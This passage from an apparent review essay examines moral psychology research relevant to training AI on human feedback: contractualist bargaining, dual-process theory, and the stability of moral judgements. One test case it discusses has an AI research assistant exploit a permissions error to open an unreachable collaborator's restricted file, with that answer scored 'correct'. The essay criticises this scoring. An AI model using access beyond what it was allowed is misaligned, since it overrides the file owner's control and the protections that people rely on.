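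Subtracting a fixed cost also makes the result depend on the units used to measure each person's gains. In Nash's original solution, these units don't matter, because multiplying one person's gains by ten makes every product ten times larger and leaves their order unchanged. Once the cost is subtracted, the same rescaling in the example would switch the choice from the rule to bargaining, although nothing about the case had changed. Developers would need a common scale for gains and costs, which the formula doesn't provide. Levine and colleagues present the formula as one possible way to make the theory precise, and leave measuring the costs and accuracy of each method to future work.

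The system also has to choose a method before it knows what result each would give, because running both to compare them would waste the effort that rules are meant to save. Levine and colleagues have the system choose based on how unusual the case is and how much is at stake.

### A test with language models

The researchers tried this on four language models from 2025: DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and o4-mini. The models judged 240 cases in which an AI agent could break a rule to get something done. In the 120 easy cases, breaking the rule would do serious harm for a small benefit to one party. In the 120 hard cases, it would do little harm and was supposed to benefit everyone. They counted keeping the rule as correct in every easy case and breaking it as correct in every hard case.

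Each model worked under four different prompts:

| Prompt | Accuracy | Text produced |
|---|---|---|
| Answer yes or no | Nearly perfect on easy cases, noticeably lower on hard ones | Very little |
| Apply simple rules | Nearly perfect on easy cases, low on hard ones | Little |
| Imagine what the parties would agree to | Nearly perfect on both | Most |
| Choose between rules and bargaining | Nearly perfect on easy cases, high on hard ones | In between, with more for hard cases |

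Letting the model choose helped most with o4-mini, the smallest model. So a short prompt can make a language model spend more effort where a simple rule is likely to fail.

The accuracy figures are much weaker evidence about moral judgement. The researchers defined the correct answer as the one that brings mutual benefit, and the bargaining prompt instructed the model to look for exactly that and to ignore other ideas about rights. It is therefore unsurprising that this prompt scored best.

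Some of the "correct" answers are debatable. In one hard case, an AI research assistant needs a figure from a restricted folder belonging to a collaborator, Dr Chen, who can't be reached. A mistake in the folder's permissions lets the assistant open the file, and its director's research group could use the figure to win $1 million. The answer marked "correct" is that the assistant should open the file. But the story includes no gain for Dr Chen, and if he gains nothing, the product of gains is zero.

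The bargaining prompt also told the models to assume that their decision wouldn't set a precedent. That assumption is reasonable for Hank, who will probably never meet such a stranger again, but not for an AI system, whose copies may face similar choices thousands of times. The theory's own universalisation test seems to fit an AI system better. If every AI assistant were free to open restricted files whenever it thought the owner would agree, access restrictions would offer little protection. Many owners would probably reject that policy even if they would have consented in a particular case.

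### When an annotator's answer is a stored rule

Levine and colleagues describe RLHF as a way of storing precedents. The trained system gives a new case the verdict that best fits the most similar cases it learned from. If the theory is right, many of the annotators' own verdicts also came from memory. An annotator's answer may then record a rule that usually leads to what people would agree to, but not why it does.

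They give the example of a town that bans noise after 10 p.m. On New Year's Eve, all the neighbours are invited to a party and have agreed that it can run late. The rule exists to protect people who would object, and here nobody does. An officer who didn't know about the agreement would reasonably stop the party, but a system given both the facts and the rule's purpose could make an exception.

Ordinary feedback data might not teach a system to do so. Suppose a dataset has 100 cases about noise at night. In 95 of them, the rule "never after 10 p.m." and the neighbours' wishes lead to the same verdict. In the other five, all the neighbours have consented, but the annotators notice this in only one case and apply the rule out of habit in the other four. A reward model that has learned the rule will match 99 of their answers, while one that has learned "only if the neighbours agree" will match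 96. Developers who chose the more accurate model would choose the one that forbids noise even when the neighbours, whom the rule is meant to protect, have agreed to it.

A better feedback model for this situation would treat a rule as evidence of what people were trying to achieve. *Resource-rational contractualism* gives an example. A traveller comes to a village where anyone can take as much water as they like from the near well, but only one bucket a week from the distant one, or one a day if they are pregnant or sick. She can work out that the distant well's water is scarce and probably cleaner. If a new spring made that water plentiful, she would also have good reason to think the villagers would relax the limit.

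Developers who accepted this view would collect more unusual cases and ask annotators whom a rule protects and whether those people would object. More answers about ordinary cases, even careful ones, wouldn't help, because the rule and its purpose lead to the same verdict in those cases.

### Bargaining power and the starting point

Agreement is a troubling standard when one side has little choice. Suppose a worker and an employer can produce 10 together, and neither has any alternative. The Nash solution gives each 5. If the employer could make 6 without this worker, while the worker still has no alternative, the Nash solution gives the employer 8 and the worker 2. Each gains 2 compared with no deal, but many people would call that wage exploitative.

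Levine and colleagues accept that bargaining theory makes predictions that many people find unjust. They say that the theory in its present form doesn't cover some moral intuitions, such as the belief that people with no bargaining power still have basic rights. Their partial answer is that people may be thinking of a bargain over rules for the whole society. Someone who doesn't know whether she will be the worker or the employer has a reason to want a decent minimum wage. This could explain the intuition, but it also lets defenders of the theory choose which bargain to appeal to. Unless they can say in advance which one people will imagine, the theory could fit either verdict on the wage.

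The list of parties causes a related difficulty. Animals and people who haven't been born can't negotiate. An imagined bargain could include them, but the formula doesn't determine who is on the list, and it gives no weight to harm to anyone left off.

The result also depends on what would happen without an agreement, even if the arrangements themselves stay the same. In the earlier example, gains of 3 and 3 beat gains of 7 and 1. If the first person already had an alternative worth 2, their gain would fall from 3 to 1 in the equal arrangement and from 7 to 5 in the unequal one. The products would then be 3 and 5, so the unequal arrangement would win.

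Choosing this starting point can itself require a moral judgement. A robber who says "your money or your life" offers a deal that leaves both sides better off than if he shoots. Levine and colleagues exclude agreements based on coercion, deception or manipulation. But to call the robber's offer coercive, one must already think he has no right to shoot, so the theory can't derive every moral rule from agreement.

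### A description or a recommendation

The experiments are reasonable evidence that some people sometimes think about agreement, but they don't show that people choose between methods by weighing benefits against costs, as the formula requires. In *Resource-Rational Virtual Bargaining for Moral Judgment*, Trujillo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) have begun to build a probabilistic model of people's judgements along these lines. In *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism*, Kardos argues that the different ways of judging may not form the proposed hierarchy, and that computational capacity alone doesn't determine which one people use.

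The theory doesn't cover all of morality either. Levine and colleagues don't claim to explain why people condemn acts with no victim, such as eating certain foods, or why parents feel a duty to provide for their children. An annotator's answers could easily include judgements of both kinds.

Developers could adopt the formula even if nobody thinks this way, since a good procedure for an AI system needn't copy human psychology. They would then need a separate argument that agreement is the right goal. They also couldn't justify overriding an annotator's rule by saying they were following the values behind it, because that is true only if her rule was a shortcut to agreement.

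Levine and colleagues suggest that some of the people who rejected every offer to Hank may have been bargaining, but put great weight on keeping rules or expected the neighbour to be furious. They propose telling such people that the neighbour would be happy with the money but can't be reached. Anyone who was imagining a bargain should become more willing to accept the offer, while anyone who was following the rule should still refuse. Some might refuse because they think only the neighbour's actual consent would make the deal acceptable. A system that corrected their answers to fit an imagined agreement would replace their values with someone else's.

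## Does moral judgement run on two processes?

Dual-process theory and resource-rational contractualism give different reasons why a hurried annotator might change her answer with more time. Dual-process theory also predicts which way answers will shift: people with less time or attention should give more deontological, rule-based judgements and fewer utilitarian ones. If this prediction were reliable, developers could correct hurried answers without asking anyone again. Psychologists have tested it on well over 10,000 people, mostly with variants of the trolley cases.

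### Brain scans and slow answers

Greene and colleagues began this research in 2001 with a brain-imaging study of why most people would flip the switch in one trolley case but wouldn't push the man off the footbridge in the other. Volunteers judged "personal" dilemmas, like the footbridge case, and "impersonal" ones, like the switch case. Personal dilemmas produced more activity in brain regions that researchers then associated with emotion, and impersonal ones produced more in regions associated with working memory. People were also especially slow to call the harm "appropriate" in personal dilemmas, as if they first had to overcome an emotional reaction.

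Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, object that the scans compared types of dilemma rather than types of verdict, so the scans didn't show that people who approve of pushing think differently from people who refuse. Inferring a mental process from an active brain region is also risky, because most regions are involved in several processes. Later research linked some of the "emotional" regions to how much detail people are holding in mind.

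Brain damage provides more direct evidence. Koenigs and colleagues (2007) tested six patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead. The patients approved of pushing the man, and of similar acts, more often than healthy people did. Critics argued that this counted against Greene's theory, because the damage included an area his team had earlier credited with the control needed for utilitarian judgements. Greene replied that the patients lacked the emotional reaction that normally holds people back, so they needed no control to overcome it. The sample was tiny, but the result suggests that emotion contributes to the refusal to push.

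Personality research supports the same conclusion. Bostyn and colleagues cite several studies in which people with more empathic concern gave more deontological judgements, with correlations between 0.17 and 0.30 in three of them. These people seem to judge this way because they find the act itself more repellent, not because they care more about the victim. Bostyn and colleagues call the link between deliberation and utilitarian judgement "more tenuous". Emotion could therefore affect moral judgement even if the theory is wrong about speed, but a feedback model that treats hurried answers differently depends on the claim about speed.

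The slow answers in the 2001 study turned out to be weak evidence for that claim. McGuire and colleagues (2009) reanalysed the data and found that a few dilemmas, in which fewer than 5% of people approved of the harm, had produced the pattern. To see how this can happen, suppose 100 people judge two dilemmas. In an easy one, 98 refuse after 3 seconds and 2 approve after 6. In a hard one, 50 refuse and 50 approve, all after 6 seconds. The average refusal takes about 4 seconds and the average approval takes 6, even though approving takes no longer than refusing in the hard dilemma.

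Greene largely accepted this criticism and shifted the emphasis to dilemmas that divide people. But Baron and Gürçay (2017) combined 26 experiments that had recorded response times and found that speed didn't reliably predict which verdict people gave.

### Does haste change the verdict?

A better test is to interfere with people's thinking while they judge. In a 2008 experiment by Greene and colleagues, 82 people judged dilemmas like the footbridge case while digits scrolled across the screen. In the cognitive load condition, they also had to press a key whenever a 5 appeared. The extra task slowed utilitarian judgements by about 0.75 seconds and had no effect on the speed of deontological ones. This fits the theory, but the extra task didn't change how often people gave each verdict. RLHF normally uses only the verdicts, so a reward model would have learned the same thing from both conditions.

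Some later experiments did find a change in the verdicts. In Suter and Hertwig (2011), people gave more deontological answers to personal dilemmas when they were hurried or told to answer quickly, but the two experiments had only 67 and 80 participants.

*Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* (Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues, 2016) reports a much larger test, with about 1,400 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States. In the main experiment, 1,102 people judged four dilemmas. Half had to answer each one within 35 seconds, and the others had to wait 35 seconds before answering. In the fumes case, a watchman can divert poisonous gas from a room with three patients to a room with one. In the lifeboat case, the passengers can stay afloat only by throwing an injured person overboard.

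| Dilemma | Approved under time pressure | Approved after a delay |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | 66% | 59% |
| Footbridge | 25% | 15% |
| Fumes | 59% | 55% |
| Lifeboat | 46% | 51% |
| Average | 48.6% | 45.3% |

The average difference is small enough to be due to chance. In the footbridge case, the standard example of an emotional refusal, hurried people were clearly more willing to push, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Only the lifeboat case moved in the predicted direction.

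Hurrying may simply have made people answer at random more often, since the footbridge text takes about half a minute to read. Random answers would pull every figure towards 50%. But about 29% of the hurried answers would have to be random to raise approval of pushing from 15% to 25%. The same rate would have lowered approval in the switch case from 59% to about 56%, but it rose to 66%. So random answers could explain the footbridge row of the table but not the whole pattern.

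A defender of the theory could also question whether the deadline made people rely more on intuition. Tinghög and colleagues checked this in a separate session with a puzzle about drawing jellybeans. 34% of hurried people made the tempting mistake, compared with 18% of the others. But the deadline in that session was 7 seconds, not 35.

They also gave 311 Swedish students either a mentally tiring task or an easier version. The students given the tiring task made slightly fewer utilitarian judgements (46.0% against 50.7%), as the theory predicts, though again the difference could be chance. Quinlan and Cohen say that low statistical power can't explain the study's failure to find effects. This is fair for the time-pressure experiment, but the experiment with the tiring task could reliably detect only effects of about a third of a standard deviation or larger, several times the size that later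 analyses suggest.

### Quick concern for outcomes

These results would make sense if people can care about outcomes without much reflection. Białek and De Neys (2017) tested this by comparing ordinary dilemmas with versions in which the harmful act would cost more lives than it saved. If people who refuse to harm someone never notice the greater good, they should be equally confident in both versions. But they were less confident in the ordinary dilemmas, where refusing meant that more people would die, even when they had to memorise a pattern of dots at the same time.

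Bago and De Neys (2019) asked people to judge each dilemma twice, first with whatever answer came to mind and then after careful thought. In about 74% of cases, people gave the utilitarian answer both times. In about 11%, they switched from the deontological answer to the utilitarian one, and in 10% they gave the deontological answer twice. In the remaining 5% or so, they switched from utilitarian to deontological. So when people ended with a utilitarian answer, they had usually started with one.

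This is a serious problem for the idea that utilitarian judgements usually come from correcting a first reaction. But thinking longer raised the utilitarian share from about 79% to 85%, and people were roughly twice as likely to switch to a utilitarian answer as away from one. Greene's theory seems to be correct for only a minority of these answers.

Bago and De Neys prefer a hybrid model, in which both kinds of judgement can be intuitive. The stronger intuition determines a person's first answer, and the difference in strength determines how likely she is to change it. If the wish to save five people has a strength of 6 and the aversion to harming one has a strength of 5, she will probably approve at first but could easily reconsider. If the strengths are 8 and 3, she probably won't reconsider. Gürçay and Baron (2017) go further and argue that both considerations are available from the start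 and compete.

A developer who based a feedback model on Greene's theory could assume that giving people more time would shift their answers towards better outcomes. Under the hybrid model, more time could shift answers either way, so she would need to know how strong both intuitions are in each case to predict which.

### Two meta-analyses and one small effect

Individual experiments disagree enough that the best evidence comes from meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. One from 2024 covered 68 studies with 14,003 participants. Researchers in those studies changed how much people deliberated by setting time limits, adding a second task, tiring them, or telling them to reflect. The combined effect was 0.06 standard deviations in the direction Greene's theory predicts (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.12), just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057).

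*Intuitive deontology?* (2025), by Fahrenwaldt, Olsen, Rahal and Fiedler, covered 731 effects from 139 studies and found a small but statistically significant effect in the same direction. The odds of a deontological judgement were 1.18 times as high when people relied on intuition as when they reflected (confidence interval 1.10 to 1.26). If half the people who reflect would refuse to cause harm, about 54% of those relying on intuition would refuse.

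The two estimates are close and their intervals overlap, although only the 2025 result was significant. On the same scale as the 2024 result, it is about 0.09 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.13. The 2025 analysis had twice as many studies and far more effects, so it could measure a small effect more precisely. The choice of studies may explain some of the remaining difference, because the 2024 analysis included only judgements about what one should do and left out experiments that asked people what they *would* do. The two analyses probably share many experiments, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation of each other.

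Even this small estimate may be too large, because journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect. In the 2024 analysis, small published studies with results against the theory were suspiciously rare. One standard correction for this changed the estimate to −0.02. Another, which tends to overcorrect, changed it to −0.11. Peer-reviewed studies had an average effect of 0.08, while the few unpublished ones averaged −0.05.

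Defenders of the theory can reply that many experiments may have failed to change how people were thinking, which would make the true effect look smaller. But in studies whose researchers checked and reported that people's thinking had changed, the effect was only 0.11. Greene and colleagues also recommended testing the theory only on personal dilemmas that divide people, but the effect for those was 0.05. Studies that combined several methods, which should have changed people's thinking the most, found a slight effect in the direction opposite to the one the theory predicts (−0.09).

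Larger effects can cancel out and leave an average near zero, as partly happened with the footbridge and lifeboat cases for Tinghög and colleagues. The results in the 2024 analysis varied much more than chance would explain. Effects were larger among students and Europeans, at 0.15 for each group, but nobody seems to have predicted this. Haste could therefore matter a lot for some questions, but developers can't tell which ones from current theories.

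In the earlier two-process illustration, the annotator chose to tell the dying father 65% of the time when calm and 27% when hurried, because λ, the share of her answers that came from intuition, rose from 0.3 to 0.8. A typical experiment shifts verdicts by only about 4 percentage points. If intuition and reflection differed as much as hers, choosing to tell him 12% and 88% of the time respectively, that shift would mean λ rose by only about 0.05. Counts of verdicts can't distinguish this from a large change in λ when intuition and reflection usually agree.

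### Separating outcomes, rules and inaction

The usual dilemmas also have a design flaw, because different motives can produce the same answer. Someone may refuse to push the man because they care strongly about the rule against killing, care little about the five workers, or dislike getting involved.

Conway and Gawronski (2013) tried to separate the first two with a method called process dissociation. They added dilemmas in which the harmful act would do more harm than it prevents, such as killing someone to spare others a minor injury. Concern for outcomes and the rule against harm both favour refusing in these cases. The model assumes that outcomes decide a person's answer with probability U. If they don't, the rule decides it with probability D, and if neither does, she accepts the harm. This gives

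P(refuse when harm does more good) = (1 − U)D

P(refuse when harm does less good) = U + (1 − U)D

U is therefore the difference between the two refusal rates. Suppose Ana and Beth each refuse 45% of the time when the harm would do more good. When it would do less good, Ana refuses 90% of the time and Beth refuses 55% of the time. For Ana, U is 0.45 and D is about 0.82. For Beth, U is 0.10 and D is 0.50. They look identical if judged only on the usual dilemmas, but Ana cares more about both outcomes and the rule.

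If Greene's theory is right, cognitive load should lower U. Conway and Gawronski found this in an experiment with 56 people. Across the 12 such studies combined in the 2024 meta-analysis (2,577 participants in total), the average effect was 0.11 standard deviations in the predicted direction, but the confidence interval included zero (−0.01 to 0.23).

Process dissociation still can't distinguish respect for a rule from a reluctance to act. The CNI model (for consequences, norms and inaction), which Gawronski and colleagues published in 2017, separates the two. In the model, a person answers according to consequences with probability C. If they don't, they follow a moral norm with probability N. If they do neither, they choose inaction with probability I and action otherwise.

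Estimating these requires some cases in which the norm forbids acting and others in which it requires acting. For example, a norm against deceiving a dying father forbids his daughter to tell him a comforting lie, but requires her to interrupt if she can when her brother is about to tell it. Each case also needs one version in which acting would do more good than harm and another in which it would do more harm than good. The table gives the percentage of people who would act, according to the model's equations. It starts with C = 0.3, N = 0.4 and I = 0.6, then raises I or N.

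| Case | Starting values | More reluctance to act (I = 0.8) | Stronger norm (N = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm forbids acting, acting does more good | 47% | 38% | 38% |
| Norm forbids acting, acting does more harm | 17% | 8% | 8% |
| Norm requires acting, acting does more good | 75% | 66% | 87% |
| Norm requires acting, acting does more harm | 45% | 36% | 57% |

Ordinary trolley cases all belong in the first row. A researcher who saw approval in that row fall from 47% to 38% would probably conclude that people had become less utilitarian, when they might only have become more reluctant to act. Researchers can use the bottom two rows to tell these explanations apart.

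When Gawronski and colleagues tested cognitive load with this model, they found that load made people more inclined to do nothing, but found no effect on sensitivity to consequences. That inclination could explain why some earlier experiments seemed to support Greene's theory, since doing nothing counts as the deontological answer in an ordinary trolley case.

But a more recent experiment suggests the opposite. Zheng, Wang and Tian (2025), in *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?*, gave students two versions of each dilemma. In one, they could sacrifice one person to save five. In the other, a friend was about to do it and they could stop him. The students had to remember a pattern of dots, which was complicated for half of them and simple for the rest. When the sacrifice required them to act, those with the complicated pattern chose it 71% of the time and those with the simple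 pattern 57%. When they only had to let the friend go ahead, the figures were 70% and 75%, a difference that could easily be chance.

Zheng and colleagues suggest that people with attention to spare think about their own responsibility for the harm, which makes them hold back. The researchers regard the result as support for the hybrid model. In a second experiment, the person to be sacrificed was a relative of the participant, and students under heavy load again chose the sacrifice more often (50% against 34%). This time, the effect of load was much the same whether or not they had to act themselves.

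Students under heavy load chose more sacrifices when they had to act, the opposite of what we would expect if load simply made people less willing to act. But the two experiments by Zheng and colleagues are small, with 97 and 98 students after exclusions, and the students said what they would do, not what was right, so it would be unwise to build either result into a feedback model. Still, the first experiment suggests that the effect of thinking less can depend on who has to act, which most earlier experiments never varied.

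### Could any result refute the theory?

Quinlan and Cohen argue, more radically, that the usual tests can't falsify dual-process theory. When researchers label a choice "utilitarian" and treat it as evidence of utilitarian reasoning, they assume that people use only the two kinds of reasoning, that each kind always favours the same option, and that nobody makes a mistake. Without those assumptions, an even split between two options could mean that everyone was choosing at random. There is also some evidence that the labels are unreliable. When Kahane and Shackel (2008) asked five philosophers about a widely used set of dilemmas, the philosophers judged that fewer than half involved a choice between a utilitarian and a deontological option.

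Quinlan and Cohen argue that process dissociation and the CNI model don't remove the problem, because both count every unexpected answer as a missing inclination. If someone wants to save as many people as possible but misreads the numbers, both models will score her as caring less about outcomes.

They add that the theory is so vague that its supporters can explain away almost any result. If load has no effect, for example, they can say the dilemma didn't provoke enough emotion. Results can also be interpreted in opposite ways. Trémolière and Bonnefon (2014) asked people to judge sacrificing one person to save either 5 or 500. Load made people less willing to save 5 but had no effect on their willingness to save 500, which the researchers took as support for the theory. Gawronski and Beer (2017) pointed out that, in the same data, the number of lives saved changed people's answers only under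 load, which would mean that people paid more attention to outcomes when they were less able to think.

The best reply is that the theory has already made predictions that could fail, and some did. It predicted that cognitive load and time pressure would reduce utilitarian verdicts, especially in personal dilemmas, but large studies found little or no such effect. Quinlan and Cohen use those failures as evidence against the theory, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that nothing could count against it. Supporters could make excuses for each failure, but that would be the supporters' fault. They would have fewer excuses if researchers fixed a study's dilemmas, methods and checks in advance.

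Greene's labels are also less of a problem than they seem, because they describe only what a verdict recommends. Experiments with cognitive load then test which process produces the verdict. If people make mistakes equally often with and without load, the mistakes will shrink the measured effect but won't create one. The objection is stronger if load itself causes mistakes, as it may well do.

The charge is fair for process dissociation, which estimates two numbers from two refusal rates and so can fit almost any pair of results. It is less fair for the CNI model, which estimates three numbers from four response rates. Under this model, the gap between "more good" and "more harm" must be the same whether the norm forbids acting or requires it. In the table, both gaps are 30 points. If people showed a gap of 30 points in one case and 10 in the other, the model would be wrong. But a good fit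 wouldn't show that concern for consequences is slow, so it wouldn't confirm Greene's theory.

Quinlan and Cohen prefer a theory that Cohen helped develop, in which a single process compares how much people value each option. These values fluctuate, so choices between options of similar value are slow and inconsistent. They explain the reluctance to push the man as a bias towards inaction, and report that the theory accounts for over 90% of the variation in several experiments. The theory is much closer to the noisy-rational model than to Greene's, and developers could approximate it by adding a bias term to the Bradley–Terry formula. But the bias would have to differ between the switch and the footbridge, and unless developers can predict it for new cases, they face the same difficulty as with λ.

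### What shifts verdicts more than haste

One review of 53 articles lists 36 situational factors that changed people's verdicts on sacrificial dilemmas without changing what utilitarianism or deontology would recommend. Wording is probably among the most important. McDonald, Graves and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) combined 146 experiments on how a question's framing affects moral judgements. When different people saw different versions, the average effect was 0.50 standard deviations, enough to turn an even split into roughly 71% to 29%. They found signs of publication bias, so the true effect is probably smaller, but an effect half as large would still shift an even split by about 11 percentage points.

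Building all 36 factors into a feedback model would be a mistake, because some may not be real. Many psychologists believed that a disgusting smell or taste made people's moral judgements harsher. *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* combined 50 studies and found an average effect of 0.11 standard deviations, which fell to −0.01 after correction for publication bias.

Some annotators judge cases in a second language, which can also change verdicts on sacrificial dilemmas, apparently because people feel more distant from the case and not because they think harder. Most annotators also judge hypothetical cases. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) told people that five mice were about to receive a painful but non-lethal shock unless the participant pressed a button to shock one mouse instead. Faced with what looked like real mice and a real machine, 16% let the five be shocked, whereas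 34% of people who only read about the situation said they would.

A large shift in judgement isn't always a sign of error. Tinghög and colleagues changed one detail of their lifeboat case halfway through the load experiment. In the first version, the injured person would die whatever happened, and 70% of the students who weren't under load approved of throwing him overboard. In the second version, he might have lived, and only 18% approved. That difference is far larger than any effect of load or time pressure in the study, but most people would consider the chance of survival a good reason to judge the cases differently. A feedback model that treated all sensitivity to the situation as bias would discard this difference too.

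Developers can safely assume that people respond to both outcomes and rules, and care whether they have to act themselves. In the example of the dying father, a choice to tell him rather than let him die in peace may reflect honesty, a willingness to intervene, or both. Adding a case in which someone else is about to lie to him would help to separate the two. The evidence doesn't justify treating quick answers as rule-based, or adjusting them towards whatever produces the better outcome.

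A developer worried that haste changes annotators' answers can test this on her own questions by randomly assigning annotators different deadlines. If opinion is about evenly split, she would need about 400 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a shift of 10 percentage points, and about 2,400 to detect a shift of 4 points, the size that *Intuitive deontology?* implies.

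## Is inconsistency in moral judgement noise, bias or change?

An experiment with deadlines compares different groups of people, so it can't show whether an annotator would repeat her answer. To find out, researchers have to ask her the same question again. If her answers differ, she may have made a random error, which averaging can reduce. But a bias may have affected her more on one occasion, or she may have changed her mind, and averaging doesn't address either of these.

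### Ten sessions with the same patients

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants had up to ten sessions over two weeks, each with 60 pairs of patients. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their features reordered to make them harder to recognise. The researchers ran two studies and analysed responses from 52 people in the larger one.

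In that study, people gave their own usual answer about 99% of the time on three easy pairs, where almost everyone agreed, and 86–88% of the time on three controversial pairs. 47 of the 52 people changed their answer to at least one of the six pairs.

Accidental clicks can't explain much of this inconsistency. After each choice, participants had to confirm which patient would get the kidney, and they went back less than 2% of the time. Haste doesn't explain it either, because participants took longer when they departed from their usual choice (13.7 seconds against 9.1 for one pair). The number of differences between the patients wasn't the main cause, since one of the easy pairs differed in all five features, as the controversial pairs did.

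Consistency depended more on how close the choice was. Boerstler and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model to estimate how highly each person valued each patient, and found that people were less consistent when their estimated values for the two patients were similar, as the noisy-rational model predicts.

The stability figures are easy to misread. A person who gives her usual answer 86% of the time will give different answers on two randomly chosen occasions about 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). The measure also makes people with no view appear to have a mild preference. Someone who answers six times by tossing a coin will, on average, give her more common answer 66% of the time.

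### Four hundred people and four kinds of stability

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger study of the same kind. The study had five sessions, about two days apart. The analysis included 404 people who completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks, and 132 people completed all five. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, described by eight features such as years on the waiting list, child dependents and past violent crimes. Six pairs appeared twice in every session.

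The researchers designed these six pairs to vary in difficulty. In the two easiest, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other. In the two hardest, four features favoured each patient. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and did so least often on the two easiest.

Those repeated pairs measure *response stability*, the share of a person's answers that match her most common one. To see whether her way of deciding had also changed, Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to her 60 choices in each session. They then compared the models' predictions on 10,000 random pairs of patients:

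model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the models from two sessions agree on 80% of the pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, model stability is 0.6. It is 1 if they always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than they would by chance.

The two measures can come apart. A woman who stops caring about dependents might still give the same answers to all six repeated pairs, if other features were enough to decide them, but her model would change. Keswani and colleagues divided participants at the middle value of each measure, which gave four groups:

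| Answers to repeated pairs | Models across sessions | People | How they seemed to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Used few features, and relied more on the main one over time |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Began with a wider spread of features, then narrowed it |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Used many features throughout |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used the most features, and changed their weights the most |

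The last column uses entropy, −Σ wₖ ln wₖ, where wₖ is feature k's share of the total influence on a person's choices. Entropy is 0 if one feature has all the influence, 0.69 if two share it equally, and 2.08 if all eight do. Entropy fell from session to session in both groups with stable answers.

Instability also made people harder to predict. The researchers trained a Bradley–Terry model, with a neural network for scoring, on 80% of each person's answers and tested it on the rest. Its error rate was on average 0.16 higher for the group that was unstable on both measures than for the group that was stable on both. When they trained GPT-2, an old language model, on everyone's pooled answers, the gap was only 0.05, but GPT-2 made more errors than the Bradley–Terry model in every group.

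Some of that 0.16 would have been there even if the models had learned people's values perfectly. If someone departs from her usual answer 20% of the time, a model that always predicts her usual answer will be wrong 20% of the time. So the higher error rate shows that people with unstable answers are harder to predict, but it doesn't show how much the models got their values wrong.

### What random error can explain

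Keswani and colleagues argue that instability in moral judgement isn't just random noise, because it was greater when people found a case hard, used more features or took longer to decide. The link with difficulty is weak evidence for this, since the noisy-rational model also predicts more changes on close cases.

Their measure of difficulty also depends on how careless each person is. They estimated the gap between two patients from each person's choices, but only β multiplied by the gap can be estimated from choices, so a careless person seems to find every case close. Boerstler and colleagues partly avoided this problem by putting every person's weights on the same overall scale, and still found the link.

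The finding about features has a similar weakness. A model that learns from only 60 error-prone choices will probably give some weight to features the person ignores, and its weights will probably differ between sessions. Someone with fixed values who makes many random errors could therefore appear to use many features and keep changing their importance. The measure of changing weights also adds up the changes from every session so far, so it can never fall. Its strong rise over time in the least stable group (a correlation of 0.74) is therefore weak evidence that their values changed.

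Boerstler and colleagues' evidence for changing values has the same gap. Models of the same person from different sessions agreed on 79.6% of all possible pairs, compared with 73.4% for models of different people. For a simulated person who always followed the same rule, agreement between sessions was 88.6%. The researchers concluded that real people had changed how they decided. But the simulated person made no errors, and a person with fixed values who made occasional errors would also score below 88.6%. A fairer comparison would give the simulated person a realistic error rate.

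Three of Keswani and colleagues' findings are harder to explain this way, because they are trends that should not appear if values and error rates both stay fixed. Models from sessions further apart agreed less, though the correlation was only −0.12. For people who were unstable on both measures, a model trained on one session made more errors the further ahead it predicted, and this was clear in three of four tests. People with stable answers increasingly relied on their most important feature.

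*Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making* reports a similar pattern within a single session. People who saw the same pair of snacks twice were more likely to repeat their choice if the two showings were close together. If their preferences had been fixed and their errors independent, the gap between showings wouldn't have mattered.

Some drift is likely, but its cause is unclear. Participants who dropped features may have been tired and looking for a shortcut, or may have worked out what they cared about. The most consistent participants tended to report that more features mattered than their choices suggested. They may have taken a shortcut, or people may name too many features when asked which of a list of eight matter.

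Interviews show more clearly how such changes happen. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), which is also about kidneys, some participants changed their minds while explaining their views about whether a feature mattered. Two of them changed their minds about dependents when the interviewer asked for their reasons. Others said they needed more information about the patients. If one of these participants assumes one day that a patient's children have another parent, and the next day that they don't, her answer may change even though her values haven't.

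Drift can also distort the values a system learns, even if the drift has no overall direction. Suppose an annotator values one answer 3 points above another on half her days, and 1 point below it on the others. Her average is +1, but with β at 1 she will choose the first answer 61% of the time, and a Bradley–Terry fit will give it an advantage of only 0.45. *Noisy Preferences in Risky Choice* makes the same point about choices between gambles, where treating fluctuating preferences as fixed can bias the estimates. It suggests estimating a spread of values for each person instead of a single one.

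### Do changed answers last?

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people to judge six sacrificial dilemmas, including the footbridge case, and to judge them again about a week later. On average, 14% of the judgements switched between "should" and "should not". More than half the participants switched on at least one dilemma, so the changes didn't come from just a few careless people. Asking each person a third time would help to distinguish changes of mind from errors.

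When 241 participants returned for a third round, those who had already changed their answer to a dilemma were more likely to change it again than those who hadn't. Random error would produce this pattern. If each answer is independent and 14% of answers change from one round to the next, someone who has just changed their answer has a 50% chance of changing it again, compared with about 8% for someone who hasn't. If most of the changes had been lasting changes of mind, people who had changed their answer once would not have been so much more likely to do so again.

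Only 16% of participants said they had changed their mind about any dilemma after thinking or talking about it, and they accounted for about 19% of the switches. This is good evidence that, over a few weeks, most reversals on such dilemmas are not reasoned changes of mind. It doesn't show that people didn't care, because someone who is deeply torn could also go back and forth.

Repeating a question is a poor way to detect bias, because a steady bias produces the same answer every time. In *Moral preference reversals*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues instead varied how they asked the question. Their six studies, with 719 people in total, showed that people could reverse their judgement of which of two actions was more moral when asked in different ways that should have been equivalent.

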